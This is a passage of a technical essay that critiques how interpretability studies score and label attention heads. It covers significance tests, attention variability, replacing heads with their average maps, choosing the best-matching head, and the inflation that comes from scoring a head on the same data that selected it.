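Averaged over all rows, the word-joining head scores lowest. On the relevant rows, it scores much higher than the weak previous-token head but still lower than the strong one, which ignores word boundaries. The researcher needs both of the first two columns to find the head they want. The word-joining head scores 0.93 higher where the function applies than where it doesn't, while the other two heads show no difference.

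Restricting the rows does not always change the ranking of the heads. If the pattern matrix is empty in the irrelevant rows, as the induction pattern is on text without repeats, those rows add nothing to any head's total. Leaving them out means dividing by fewer rows, which raises every "mul" score by the same factor and keeps the ranking the same. The ranking can change if the pattern marks cells in the irrelevant rows, as it does here, or if the detector excludes the resting token and so divides each head's total by a different amount.

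### Testing whether the average is high enough

Another response is to keep the average but add a statistical test. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) objected that earlier studies assigned roles to BERT's heads from average scores without checking significance, and that each study used its own scores and thresholds. It proposed one score for all roles.

For each token, a role has an "attention sieve", the set of tokens that a head with this role should attend to. A local head's sieve contains the tokens up to two positions away, including the current one. A syntactic head's sieve contains the grammatically related tokens, a block head's the tokens in the same sentence and a delimiter head's the special markers. The sieve bias is the average attention on a token in the sieve divided by the average attention on any token in the input. With S for the sieve of token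 t and n for the number of tokens in the input:

```
β(t) = [ Σ_{s in S} a(t, s) / |S| ] / [ Σ_j a(t, j) / n ]
```

Since the row sums to 1, this equals n · m / |S|, where m is the share of attention on the sieve. Uniform attention gives 1 for every role and text length, so the chance level no longer varies.

Sieve bias cannot exceed n / |S|, the number of tokens in the input divided by the number in the sieve, so a fixed threshold is harder to reach on short inputs. Pande and colleagues count a head as having a role if its mean sieve bias is above 3. With a sieve of five tokens, a head must put 15% of its attention on the sieve to score 3 on an input of 100 tokens, and 75% on an input of 20. On an input of 15 tokens, a token in the middle cannot score more than 3. The paper describes the threshold as three times the attention on tokens outside the sieve, but the denominator also includes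 tokens in the sieve. In the 20-token case, a score of 3 means nine times as much attention per token inside the sieve as outside.

The ceiling is lower still for block heads. If an input consists of two sentences with a and b tokens, a head that attends only to the current sentence scores (a + b)/a on each token in the first and (a + b)/b on each token in the second. The average over all tokens is exactly 2 for any sentence lengths. Counting the special markers raises it slightly, but only very short inputs could reach 3. Yet Pande and colleagues report block heads in all three of their tasks with paired sentences. They don't explain how they combine token scores into one score per input, and their code may count something that the formula leaves out, such as padding.

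They trained their own copy of BERT-base, adapted it separately to four standard language tasks and scored all 144 heads on 1,000 inputs per task. The scores of one head, which they plot as an example, are widely spread and skewed across inputs. They therefore applied a one-sided z-test to each head and role. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is 3 or less, and a head gets the role if the p-value is below 0.05. With s for the standard deviation of a head's scores:

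```
z = (mean − 3) / (s / √1000)
```

A head passes if z is above 1.645, so its mean must exceed 3 by more than 0.052 · s. With so many inputs, this is almost the same as checking whether the mean is above 3. Pande and colleagues show that their example head would get the role based on its mean but fails the test, so its mean must have been extremely close to the threshold.

Only 1.8% of the p-values lie between 0.05 and 0.95, which they also take as a sign of clear results. But a p-value falls in that range only if the mean is within 0.052 standard deviations of the threshold, so almost any threshold would have left few p-values there.

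More seriously, a significant mean doesn't show that a head behaves consistently. A head could score 18 on 200 of the 1,000 inputs and 0.5 on the other 800. Its mean would be 4.0 and its standard deviation 7.0, so testing whether the mean exceeds 3 would give a z of 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.000003. The head would pass despite scoring below chance on four inputs out of five, while a head that scored 2.9 on every input would fail. Pande and colleagues worried that outliers inflate averages, but they still tested the average. Testing whether the head scores above 3 on a majority of inputs would have addressed that worry.

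The threshold also came from the scores being tested. The mean across all heads and roles was about 2.8, and they rounded up to 3. Using one round number for the whole study leaves much less room for a lucky result than choosing a threshold for each head would, but the only independent justification for 3 is that it is a plausible multiple. They also don't describe a correction for running about 2,160 tests, though it would probably change few labels because so few p-values were intermediate.

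Pande and colleagues found that between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local heads, with a mean of 70.9%. Local and syntactic scores had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. They explain that grammatically related words tend to be close together, so a head that attends to nearby words attends to related words too. For most of the syntactic heads, the label may therefore describe nothing more than attention to nearby tokens. The test cannot rule this out, because a purely positional head can have a high and perfectly steady syntactic score.

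Vig and Belinkov measured the share of each GPT-2 head's attention that connects words in a grammatical relation. L4H11 had the highest share, 0.42, but it simply attends to the previous token. In their Wikipedia sentences, neighbouring words have a 42% chance of being in a grammatical relation, so attending to the previous token is enough to produce that score.

### Measuring how much attention varies

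Vig and Belinkov could recognise L4H11 as positional because they had a second measure, attention variability. It compares each attention map with the head's average map:

```
Variability = Σ_x Σ_i Σ_j | a_ij(x) − ā_ij |  /  ( 2 · Σ_x Σ_i Σ_j a_ij(x) )
```

Here a_ij(x) is the attention from token i to token j on input x, and ā_ij is its mean over all inputs. Variability is 0 for a head with the same map on every input and approaches 1 for a head whose attention never falls on the same cell twice. For the four verb sentences above, each row differs from the average by 0.75 in one cell and by 0.25 in three. These differences sum to 6 over the four rows, and dividing by 2 · 4 gives a variability of 0.75. The head that always spreads its attention evenly gets 0, so variability distinguishes the two heads even though their averaged maps are the same. L4H11 has a variability of 0.004, the lowest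 in the model.

The measure covered only the first ten tokens of each sentence, so that every cell had enough data. The positional patterns seemed consistent over the whole sentence, but the measure could miss a head whose attention varies mainly over longer distances.

They considered using the variance but rejected it, because many heads that depend on content have a very low variance once attention to the first token is removed. Suppose one head puts all its attention on a particular cell for 1 input out of 100 and none for the others, while another head's attention to that cell switches between 0.3 and 0.7. The first head has a variance of about 0.01 and the second 0.04, even though the first depends more on the input. Variability divides by the amount of attention in the cell, so it ranks them correctly, at 0.99 and 0.20.

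Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix*, adapted the measure to models that attend in both directions. In BERT and two related models, it is high from the fifth layer onwards. BERT's attention to the separator also becomes high there. This would be expected if heads that respond to content attend to the separator when that content is absent, but the overlap in layers is weak evidence.

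High variability suggests that an averaged map describes the head badly, but it doesn't measure the size of the error or identify the head's function.

### Replacing a head with its average map

We can directly test whether the average is good enough by substituting it for the head's real attention and running the model. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) made this substitution in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* to reduce the compute needed for training. A replaced head uses the same attention map on every input, but the values it reads still depend on the text.

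Li and colleagues show that the mean is the best possible choice for a fixed map if the error is the squared difference per cell. For any fixed map P, with Ā for the mean map and T for the number of tokens:

```
error(P) = error(Ā) + ‖P − Ā‖² / T²
```

The second term is never negative, so the error is smallest when P is the mean, Ā. The remaining error, error(Ā), is the variance of the head's attention across inputs, so the variance equals the squared error of the best constant description.

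For their main experiments they trained a GPT-style model with 144 heads and 124 million parameters. Halfway through training, they estimated each head's mean map from 32 texts, replaced the maps of the 36 lowest-variance heads with these means, and continued training. The final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.77% higher than without the replacement, averaged over three runs. Replacing half of the heads raised it by 2.49%. When they chose 25% of the heads at random instead, with the same number from each layer, the increase was nearly twice as large as with the lowest-variance heads, so variance does help to find heads whose maps can be replaced by an average.

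The figure of 0.77% makes averages look better than they are, because the rest of the model had half of its training left to adapt. When Li and colleagues replaced the 25% of heads with the least variance after training had ended, perplexity rose by 8.17%, which is the relevant figure for describing a finished model. In a test halfway through training, replacing a single head from this lowest quarter raised perplexity by only 0.058% on average. Replacing 36 together raised it by 5.1% before any further training, more than twice the sum of the individual increases.

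The further training also makes it hard to judge how good the fixed map is. Besides the mean, Li and colleagues tried four other kinds of fixed map, including one made from random preferences for positions and distances. After they replaced 25% of the heads and continued training, perplexity rose by between 0.66% and 0.78% for all five. The mean did best, but the model recovered almost as well with an arbitrary map, so its recovery is weak evidence that the mean described the original head. Their results for Qwen3-4B, a finished model, are better evidence. Replacing 10% of its heads without retraining lowered accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points on average, and replacing 20% or 30% lowered it further.

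Two further findings help identify which heads an average describes. Li and colleagues stored the mean maps of the replaced heads as one preference for each position and one for each distance, with almost no effect on the final perplexity. These heads therefore behave as positional heads, at least in their effect on the model's predictions. They also spread their attention widely, putting only 19% of it on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers.

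In this model, selecting heads by low variance did not pick out conditional heads that attend to the first token nearly all the time. The replaced heads put only 0.023% of their attention on that token. I would still check this in a model with as much null attention as GPT-2, because such heads have maps that rarely change and could be selected too.

Li and colleagues also tried selecting heads by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from each row to the mean row. This equals the entropy of the averaged row minus the average entropy of the separate rows, so it is ln 4 in the example with the four verbs. It measures exactly the sharpness lost through averaging, but it was a worse guide than variance to which heads to replace. At 25%, the final perplexity increased by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% when they selected by variance. How badly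 an average misrepresents a head's attention evidently doesn't determine how much the misrepresentation harms the model.

### How often retrieval heads activate

Retrieval heads copy facts from a long text into the answer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) directly measures how often they are active by hiding a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long text and asking the model about it. A head's retrieval score depends on how many of the sentence's tokens activate it on average, while its activation frequency is how often at least one token does. A head with a high frequency but a low score is a conditional head, active only on particular words such as "eating a sandwich".

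Twelve heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B were active in every context tested, as were 36 heads in a long-context version of Yi-6B. The weaker heads responded only to certain tokens and contexts.

An activation frequency of 1 is easier to reach than it may appear. The hidden sentence has about 20 tokens, so a head with only a 5% chance of activating on each token would respond to at least one of them 64% of the time, if the activations were independent. The same head would look more reliable on a longer sentence. It helps to read the frequency alongside the score, because the score measures how much of the sentence the head covers, while the frequency shows whether the head ever misses the sentence entirely.

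*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracks the scores token by token as the model generates its answer and finds that they fluctuate considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 different heads were active at some point. Researchers often use a fixed list of the 20 heads with the highest average scores, which can include at most 8% of these. However, 238 is not a count of important retrieval heads, because it depends on the cutoff for being active and can only grow as the answer gets longer. The two papers are compatible because a small group of heads is almost always active, while a much larger group is active occasionally. Ranking heads by average score inherently favours the small group.

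### Reporting the whole distribution

The simplest improvement is to publish more than the mean. Quantiles and the share of inputs above a threshold are enough to distinguish the two heads with an average of 0.108:

| Head | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Share of inputs above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.108 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Steady | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0% |

Both numbers can be computed from the scores that go into the average, without running the model again. If the function concerns particular words, the same statistics should be computed over rows instead of texts, separately for rows where the function applies and rows where it does not. The threshold needs to be well above the score expected by chance for a text of that length, or the share will mostly reflect noise.

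Studying rare activity also takes more data than estimating an average. A head that is active on 1% of texts has a 61% chance of being inactive on every text in a sample of 50. A sample of 1,000 texts would contain about ten active cases on average, which is enough to examine but too few to estimate precisely the share of texts on which the head is active.

Example maps should come from the whole range of scores. A researcher can choose score percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th, before looking at any maps, and then show the map at each one. Papers more often show the strongest examples. Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by the largest single attention weight, which is a good way to discover what a head can do, and they note that most heads responded to several types of pattern. But the top-ranked examples look equally convincing whether a head follows its pattern in every sentence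 or in only a handful out of 100,000.

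## How the best-matching head is chosen and reported

Researchers often score every head but report only the highest scorer. *What Does BERT Look At?* did this for BERT-base in a table that lists one attention head for each of 14 grammatical relations. The table's rows range from strong evidence that a head follows grammar to almost no evidence.

### One head per grammatical relation

A grammatical relation links a dependent word to the word that governs it. In "she ate the cake", the direct object "cake" depends on "ate", and the determiner "the" depends on "cake". (Linguists call the governing word the "head" of the relation, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

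The test text came from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of articles with grammatical annotations. BERT splits about 8% of these words into several tokens, so *What Does BERT Look At?* converted the attention maps from tokens to words. It summed the attention to a split word's tokens and averaged the attention from them, so the attention from each word still adds up to 1. A head's score is the percentage of words for which it attends most to the correct word.

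Each head had two chances at each relation, because dependents might attend to governing words or the other way round. With 144 heads, that makes 288 scores per relation, and the table gives only the highest. Beside it is a positional baseline, the score of the best rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. These are ten of the 15 rows, with the difference between the two scores added:

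| Relation | Example | Top head | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | cake → ate | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| Determiner | the → cake | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary | was → sold | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Subject | she → ate | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 13.0 |
| Auxiliary | will → sell | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 9.6 |
| Particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 7.7 |
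| Adjective | old → car | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 7.3 |
| Preposition | in → lives | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 4.9 |
| Noun compound | stock → market | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 0.2 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 8.2 |

Head 8-10, the tenth head of layer 8, finds the verb of a direct object more than twice as often as a baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed distance. For noun compounds, the top head and the baseline are about equally accurate. Across all relations, the best head is right about a third of the time, compared with about a quarter for always picking the next word.

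According to the paper, heads do particularly well on the relations shown in the table. On many others, BERT only slightly beats the baseline, so the paper concludes that individual heads don't capture grammatical structure as a whole. The caption describes the table as the ten most common relations plus five that heads do well on. If those five are the last rows, as the order suggests, their median gain is 36.2 points, compared with 9.6 for the other nine relations. Including them makes the table look considerably stronger than a list of only the most common relations would.

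Later papers don't always repeat the warning. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites the BERT results to support the statement that interpretability research "consistently finds that specific heads specialize to linguistic relations", though it then mentions that many heads are redundant and that a head's effect can depend on context.

### What the positional baseline controls for

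The verb comes two words before its direct object in "ate the cake" and "read a book", one word before it in "drinks tea" and four words before it in "bought a very old car". The best fixed distance is two words back, which is right half the time. A head that also scores 50% on these phrases may simply be attending two words back.

A head that clearly beats the baseline must be using something other than one fixed distance, but it may not be using grammar. For determiners, the baseline reaches only 51.7%, probably because adjectives and other nouns often come between "the" and its noun. A rule that picks the next noun, or the last one if several stand in a row, would presumably do much better without any parsing. Head 8-11 scores 94.3%, which is too high for a fixed distance but could come from a rule like this.

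*What Does BERT Look At?* used stronger baselines for coreference, the task of working out which earlier expression a word or phrase refers to. All figures are percentages of correct choices:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest earlier mention | 27 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 |
| BERT head 5-4 | 65 |
| Rule-based system with four steps | 69 |

Head 5-4 scores more than twice as high as a rule that picks the nearest mention, but only 13 points higher than one that matches the main word, and lower than a short list of hand-written rules. How impressive the head seems therefore depends heavily on which baseline a paper reports. The head beats word matching on all three kinds of expression tested. Its smallest lead is 6 points, on proper names, where word matching already works well.

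Testing the same head on languages with different word orders is another way to separate grammar from distance. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a multilingual version of BERT and 1,000 sentences in 18 languages. They turned each head's attention into a tree of linked words and counted how many of the correct links it contained. Linking words at the best fixed distance finds 39% of the links between subjects and verbs in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object and its modifiers often stand between the two. The same head, 3-9, finds 60% in English and 52% in Hindi. A head that relied on a fixed distance would have scored far lower in Hindi, so the two scores together are much better evidence that the head follows grammar than a gain over the English baseline alone.

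It is therefore easy to mistake position for grammar in English. But different heads matched direct objects best in different languages, so the case linking head 3-9 to subjects doesn't extend to every relation in the table.

### An uneven search

Comparing a model with a baseline is fair only if both choose their best result from a similar number of candidates. In the BERT table, the baseline's best distances all lie between two words back and two words ahead. The paper doesn't state how many distances were tried, but a handful would cover that range. The model had 288 candidates, so its best score benefited far more from chance.

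BERT also has an advantage unrelated to chance, because some of its heads attend mostly to neighbouring words. It has five next-token heads and four that put more than half of their attention on the previous token. A head that always picks the next word would match the baseline's 70.2% on noun compounds. For relations between neighbouring words, the top head will therefore probably come close to or beat the baseline even if no head responds to grammar. The 0.2-point gain for noun compounds is about what one would expect from searching through such heads, but the 46.8-point gain for direct objects is far too large to explain this way.

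One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the baseline more rules to choose from, such as a separate distance for each part of speech or "the nearest verb to the left". Another is to run the same search on a randomly initialised model with the same number of heads.

One scoring decision also favours the winning head for possessives, 7-6. In a phrase like "John's book", the treebank marks "John" as the possessor, but head 7-6 links "book" with "'s". *What Does BERT Look At?* counts this as correct and gives the head 80.5%, against a baseline of 47.7%. The decision is reasonable, since treebanks differ on such conventions and the model wasn't trained on this one. But a researcher would probably think of this exception only after seeing what the head does, and adjusting the scoring to suit one head adds flexibility to a search that already has 288 candidates. The paper also doesn't say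 whether the same exception applied to the baseline.

### Winning a relation without specialising in it

Head 4-10 wins four relations: noun compounds, adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. It can't be specialised in all four at once. Checking for specialisation requires a table with a row for every head and a column for every function. Here is an invented one, with the highest score in each column in bold:

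| Head | Direct object | Determiner | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **82** | **85** | 70 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 79 | 18 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 12 | **83** |

A paper that reports only the best head for each relation would name head A for direct objects and determiners and head D for subjects. Calling A "the direct-object head" would be misleading, because A does well on everything. B is much more specialised in direct objects, but the paper would leave it out because it scores two points lower.

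Each row shows whether a head is specialised in one function, and each column shows whether other heads serve that function too. D is clearly specialised in subjects, but A also finds many of them. B is clearly specialised in direct objects, but A and C find them about as often. A list of winners contains only one cell from each column, so it can't show whether a head is specialised or whether other heads serve the same function.

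Raw scores in different columns aren't directly comparable, because some functions are easier to match by position. A simple correction is to divide the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain:

```
share of baseline errors removed = (accuracy − baseline) / (100 − baseline)
```

| Relation won by head 4-10 | Accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive auxiliary | 82.5 | 71% |
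| Auxiliary | 81.1 | 34% |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 23% |
| Noun compound | 70.4 | 1% |

By accuracy, head 4-10 seems about equally good at all four relations, but after the correction, passive auxiliaries stand out. The head also doesn't simply pick the next word, since that would have given it only 40.5% accuracy on passive auxiliaries.

All four relations run from a word to a later one that it modifies or helps, as in "old car" or "was sold". The head plausibly has one broader function that the treebank's labels divide into four. In that case the head may well be specialised, but the table has no row for its function.

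The published table doesn't give head 4-10's scores on the other ten relations, but its row for all relations together shows that no head gets more than 34.5% overall. Head 4-10 gets at least 70% on four relations, so its accuracy on all the remaining words must average less than 34.5%. Head 4-10 therefore can't be like head A, which does well on everything. This supports the paper's statement that no single head performs well on many relations, though head 4-10 could still come a close second on a few more.

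The table should also include functions outside grammar. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out that attention heads also capture relationships such as coreference, and argues that selecting heads for syntax works best only if each selected head captures only syntax. A head that looks specialised when compared across 14 grammatical relations might do something else on most text.

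### Thresholds instead of winners

Reporting every head above a threshold avoids some of these problems. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) labelled heads in models that translate from English into Russian, German or French. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the word before or after.

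For a grammatical relation, a head had to be at least 10% more accurate than a rule that picks the most common relative position. They tested four relations in both directions: subjects, direct objects, adjectives and adverbs. These are the best heads and baselines for the English–Russian model trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text:

| Relation | From | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
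| Subject | verb | 45 | 35 |
| Subject | subject | 52 | 35 |
| Direct object | verb | 78 | 41 |
| Direct object | object | 73 | 41 |
| Adjective | noun | 74 | 72 |
| Adjective | adjective | 82 | 72 |
| Adverb | verb | 48 | 46 |
| Adverb | adverb | 52 | 46 |

Listing only the best-matching head for each relation would put a head in every one of these rows. With the threshold, a relation can have no head, one head or several. No head qualifies for attention from nouns to their adjectives, because the best one is only two points above the baseline. Voita and colleagues found several heads for the same relation, and some heads that served more than one function, such as attending from subjects to verbs and from verbs to objects.

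The threshold "at least 10% higher" needs an exact definition, because it could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the baseline. The best head for attention from adverbs to verbs scores 52 against a baseline of 46. That is six points higher, or 13% of the baseline, so it meets the threshold only on the second reading. There are 16 comparisons, counting those for a second English–Russian model trained on film subtitles. Based on the rounded figures, 9 of them reach ten points and 12 exceed the baseline by at least a tenth.

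A fixed threshold in points also penalizes relations with a high baseline. In the BERT table, 8 of the 14 relations have a gain of at least ten points. Particles, as in "gave up", cannot reach that threshold because their baseline of 91.4% leaves only 8.6 points to gain. But head 6-7 makes about 90% fewer errors than the baseline on particles, the largest relative reduction in the table. A threshold on relative error reduction would accept this head and still reject the best-matching head for noun compounds.

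Even with a well-chosen threshold, the labels don't show how far above it each head scores. The head for direct objects in BERT and one that barely reaches ten points would get the same label. Publishing the scores along with the labels solves this and lets readers apply a different threshold.

### The "best head" in an image model

The meaning of "best" depends on whether a researcher chooses one head for the whole dataset or a new one for each input. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method for training image models without labels. These models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra token collects information about the whole image, and its attention in the last layer often covers the main object.

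To measure this, they turned attention into a mask by keeping the patches that received the most attention, up to 60% of the total attention. They compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines by Jaccard similarity, which divides the area two shapes share by the area they cover together. On a scale from 0 to 100, a small DINO model scored 45.9, and the same architecture trained with labels scored 27.3.

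The caption says "We show the best head for both models" about the example images. It doesn't say whether Caron and colleagues picked the head separately for each image, or whether the scores in the table below the images also come from the best head. The small model has six heads per layer, so the answer could matter a lot, as this invented example with three heads shows:

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Best head for this image |
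|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 60 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Boat | 15 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Bird | 15 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| **Average** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

No single head averages more than 30, but choosing the best one for each image gives 60. Reaching 60 requires already knowing the object's outline and using it to pick the head, so the figure doesn't measure how well any one head performs.

At least one public script for this kind of evaluation, *evaluate_segmentation.py*, written by a different group, compares every head's mask with each object in an image and keeps the highest similarity. It then averages these scores over objects and images. The best-matching head can therefore differ between images, and even between objects in the same image.

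This isn't evidence that Caron and colleagues did the same. But the choice matters here because their example maps show different heads attending to different objects or parts of objects. Their appendix adds to the uncertainty, since it reports the same scores for the small model with masks that keep 80% of the attention instead of 60%.

The comparison between training methods is more reliable than the scores themselves. Both models have six heads per layer, so if both were scored the same way, each had the same number of chances to produce a good match, and a gap of 18.6 points is hard to explain by the choice of the best head. Supporting the stronger claim that a particular head in the last layer outlines objects would require choosing one head for the whole dataset.

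### What a list of winners leaves out

The most obvious omission is the second-best head's score. If head 8-10 finds 86.8% of verbs for direct objects, there is good reason to single it out when the next head finds 50%, but the choice is nearly arbitrary when the next head finds 86%. *What Does BERT Look At?* gives some reason to expect close scores, because it also compared all pairs of heads and found several clusters that behave alike, often within one layer. Ravishankar and colleagues likewise found that nearly all heads in layer 7 of multilingual BERT recovered sentence structure comparatively well, though the top head for English was in layer 10.

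The spread of scores over all heads can change how a result is interpreted. Ravishankar and colleagues then trained multilingual BERT to parse sentences, in one version adjusting only the parts of the model that produce queries and keys. The top head's score for English rose from 47 to 65, but the average over heads hardly improved, which suggests that training sharpened only a few of them. Someone who saw only the top score might conclude that the model's attention in general had become more grammatical.

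A list of the best matches also leaves out the patterns that failed. Someone who tests 50 hypothetical functions and publishes the five with the best matches has run a much larger search than the paper shows. The number of attempts is hard to reconstruct later, particularly when researchers look at attention maps first and write down the functions afterwards. Voita and colleagues identified their three kinds of head, for neighbouring words, grammatical relations and rare words, by examining the maps of the heads that mattered most to the translations. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but it leaves no definite list of those they considered and dropped.

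Finally, several heads may share a function that none of them performs well alone. *What Does BERT Look At?* trained a simple classifier that combines the attention weights of all 144 heads in both directions. It found the governing word 61% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best single head, and 77% when it also received information about the words. Part of this improvement comes from training on labelled sentences, which the single heads didn't have. Still, a search for the single best head misses most of what BERT's attention reveals about grammar. For shared functions, reporting a group of heads chosen on separate data makes more sense.

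Theory doesn't settle how often heads should share a function. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied a simplified attention model whose data contained a known number of hidden features. With modified versions of softmax that reduce attention from irrelevant heads, about one head per feature was enough, and the others could be removed without much loss. Naming one head per function would describe such a model well. Nobody has shown that large language models divide functions among heads this way, and the classifier results for BERT suggest that BERT doesn't.

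Publishing the complete head-by-function table would fix all of these omissions. For BERT, the table would contain 288 scores for each of 14 relations, or 4,032 numbers, which fit easily into a data file. The paper's code is public, in a repository called *attention analysis*, and includes notebooks that reproduce its tables. The Penn Treebank's annotations aren't free, so the accompanying data contains dummy labels instead. Anyone with the real labels could compute the missing scores and see how close the runners-up came.

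## Why scoring a head on the data that selected it inflates the result

A head's score depends partly on which texts happen to be in the test set. Picking the highest-scoring of many heads therefore favours heads that those particular texts suit, so the winner's score is usually due partly to luck. A researcher who reports that score as the head's accuracy will, on average, overstate it, an error called selection inflation or the winner's curse.

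### How chance helps the winner

A head's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited amount of text of the same kind. Any real test gives

```
observed score = true score + noise
```

The noise in a head's score averages out to zero over repeated tests if the head was chosen in advance, but not if it was chosen because it scored highest, since positive noise contributed to that score.

Suppose 144 heads, as many as BERT-base has, all find the right word exactly half the time, and a researcher tests them on 1,000 words. With p for the true accuracy and n for the number of cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the noise, is

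```
s = √( p · (1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.5 · 0.5 / 1000 ) ≈ 1.6 percentage points
```

Most heads will score between 47% and 53%, but the top one will score about 54%. On new text, its score will drop to about 50%, like the others.

An ordinary error bar doesn't account for selecting the best head. The 95% confidence interval around a score of 54% runs from about 51% to 57%, which excludes the true value. In this example, if the heads' noise is independent, the interval around the top-scoring head lies entirely above the true value in about 97% of searches, whereas the interval for a head chosen in advance would do so only 2.5% of the time.

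For m equally good heads with independent, normally distributed noise, the expected excess is the standard error times the average maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is about 2.6 for 144 heads and 3.0 for the 384 heads of BERT-large. It has no simple formula, but an upper bound is easy to derive. Let Z₁ to Z_m be the noise of each head in standard errors, and let t be any positive number. Then

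```
exp(t · E[max Z]) ≤ E[exp(t · max Z)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t · Z_h)] = m · exp(t²/2)
```

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the last uses a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln m)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln m), so

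```
expected excess ≤ s · √(2 ln m)
```

The bound is 3.2 standard errors for 144 heads and 3.4 for 384, slightly above the actual values. The derivation does not require the heads to be independent, so the bound also holds for heads that behave alike.

The next table gives the expected excess in percentage points when every head has a true accuracy of 50%. The last row uses the head count of Mistral-Large.

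| Heads searched | 27 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 25 | 13 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 384 | 28 | 15 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 8,448 | 35 | 19 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

The excess depends far more on the number of cases than on the number of heads. Going from 144 heads to 8,448 raises it by less than half, while going from 1,000 cases to 27 multiplies it by about six. So if the test set is large, the excess is only a little greater for newer models with thousands of heads than for BERT.

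Positively correlated cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 1,000 words come from 50 passages, 20 from each, a head may tend to do well on some passages and badly on others. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes within a passage, the 1,000 words contain about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the expected excess for 144 heads rises from 4 points to 9.

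### Twenty-seven clausal subjects

A column in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can affect a published result. The study tested versions of BERT-large and a related model, RoBERTa, on English sentences with grammatical annotations. It counted a link between two words as found if either word attended most to the other, and reported the highest accuracy among all 384 heads for each relation.

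Most of the relations in their results are common, but one is the clausal subject, where a whole clause serves as the subject, as in "railing against trade makes sense". These are the best scores for it, with the number of correct cases that each percentage implies:

| Model or baseline | Accuracy | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 63.0 | 17 |
| BERT (cased) | 55.6 | 15 |
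| BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA | 51.9 | 14 |
| BERT (uncased) | 48.1 | 13 |
| RoBERTa | 44.4 | 12 |
| Best fixed distance | 25.9 | 7 |
| BERT with random weights | 22.2 | 6 |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test set contained 27 clausal subjects. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, which covers the current release of the same collection, also lists 27 and counts three passive ones separately.

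Htut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, helps the model with long-distance relations between clauses. For clausal subjects, the evidence is 17 correct cases, compared with 13 before fine-tuning and 14 after fine-tuning on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

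A difference of four cases is weak evidence. The scores of 17 and 13 would be most convincing if one head in each model had been fixed before the test, and the MNLI model's head had got the same 13 cases right as the other head, plus four more. Even then, if each of the four disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

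The way the relation was chosen further weakens the evidence. Htut and colleagues explain that they added two rarer relations to a table of frequent ones because these two show the advantage of the MNLI model. A gain that was included because it was large will probably shrink on new text. The score for the other added relation, adverbial clauses, also rises, from 26.6% to 34.5%, so the conclusion may still be right.

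Luck could also explain much of the apparent lead over the positional baseline. If BERT had 384 independent heads, each exactly as accurate as the best fixed distance (26%), the best of them would be expected to get about 14 of the 27 cases right. The best head in uncased BERT got 13. Most real heads are surely less accurate than 26%, and many behave alike, but even 20 independent heads with that accuracy would be expected to produce a best score of 11.

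By contrast, Universal Dependencies counts 1,392 ordinary subjects, such as "she" in "she ate", in the same collection. If all 384 heads had a true accuracy equal to the 40.4% baseline, the best would be expected to score only about 44% on that many cases. Uncased BERT's best head scored 60.7%, so it clearly finds many subjects that guessing at a fixed distance misses. The two results appear in the same table in the same format, and only the number of cases shows how different they are.

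### What a model with random weights can score

The last row of the clausal-subject table comes from an untrained BERT-large. Its heads can't have learned any grammar, yet the best one got 22.2%.

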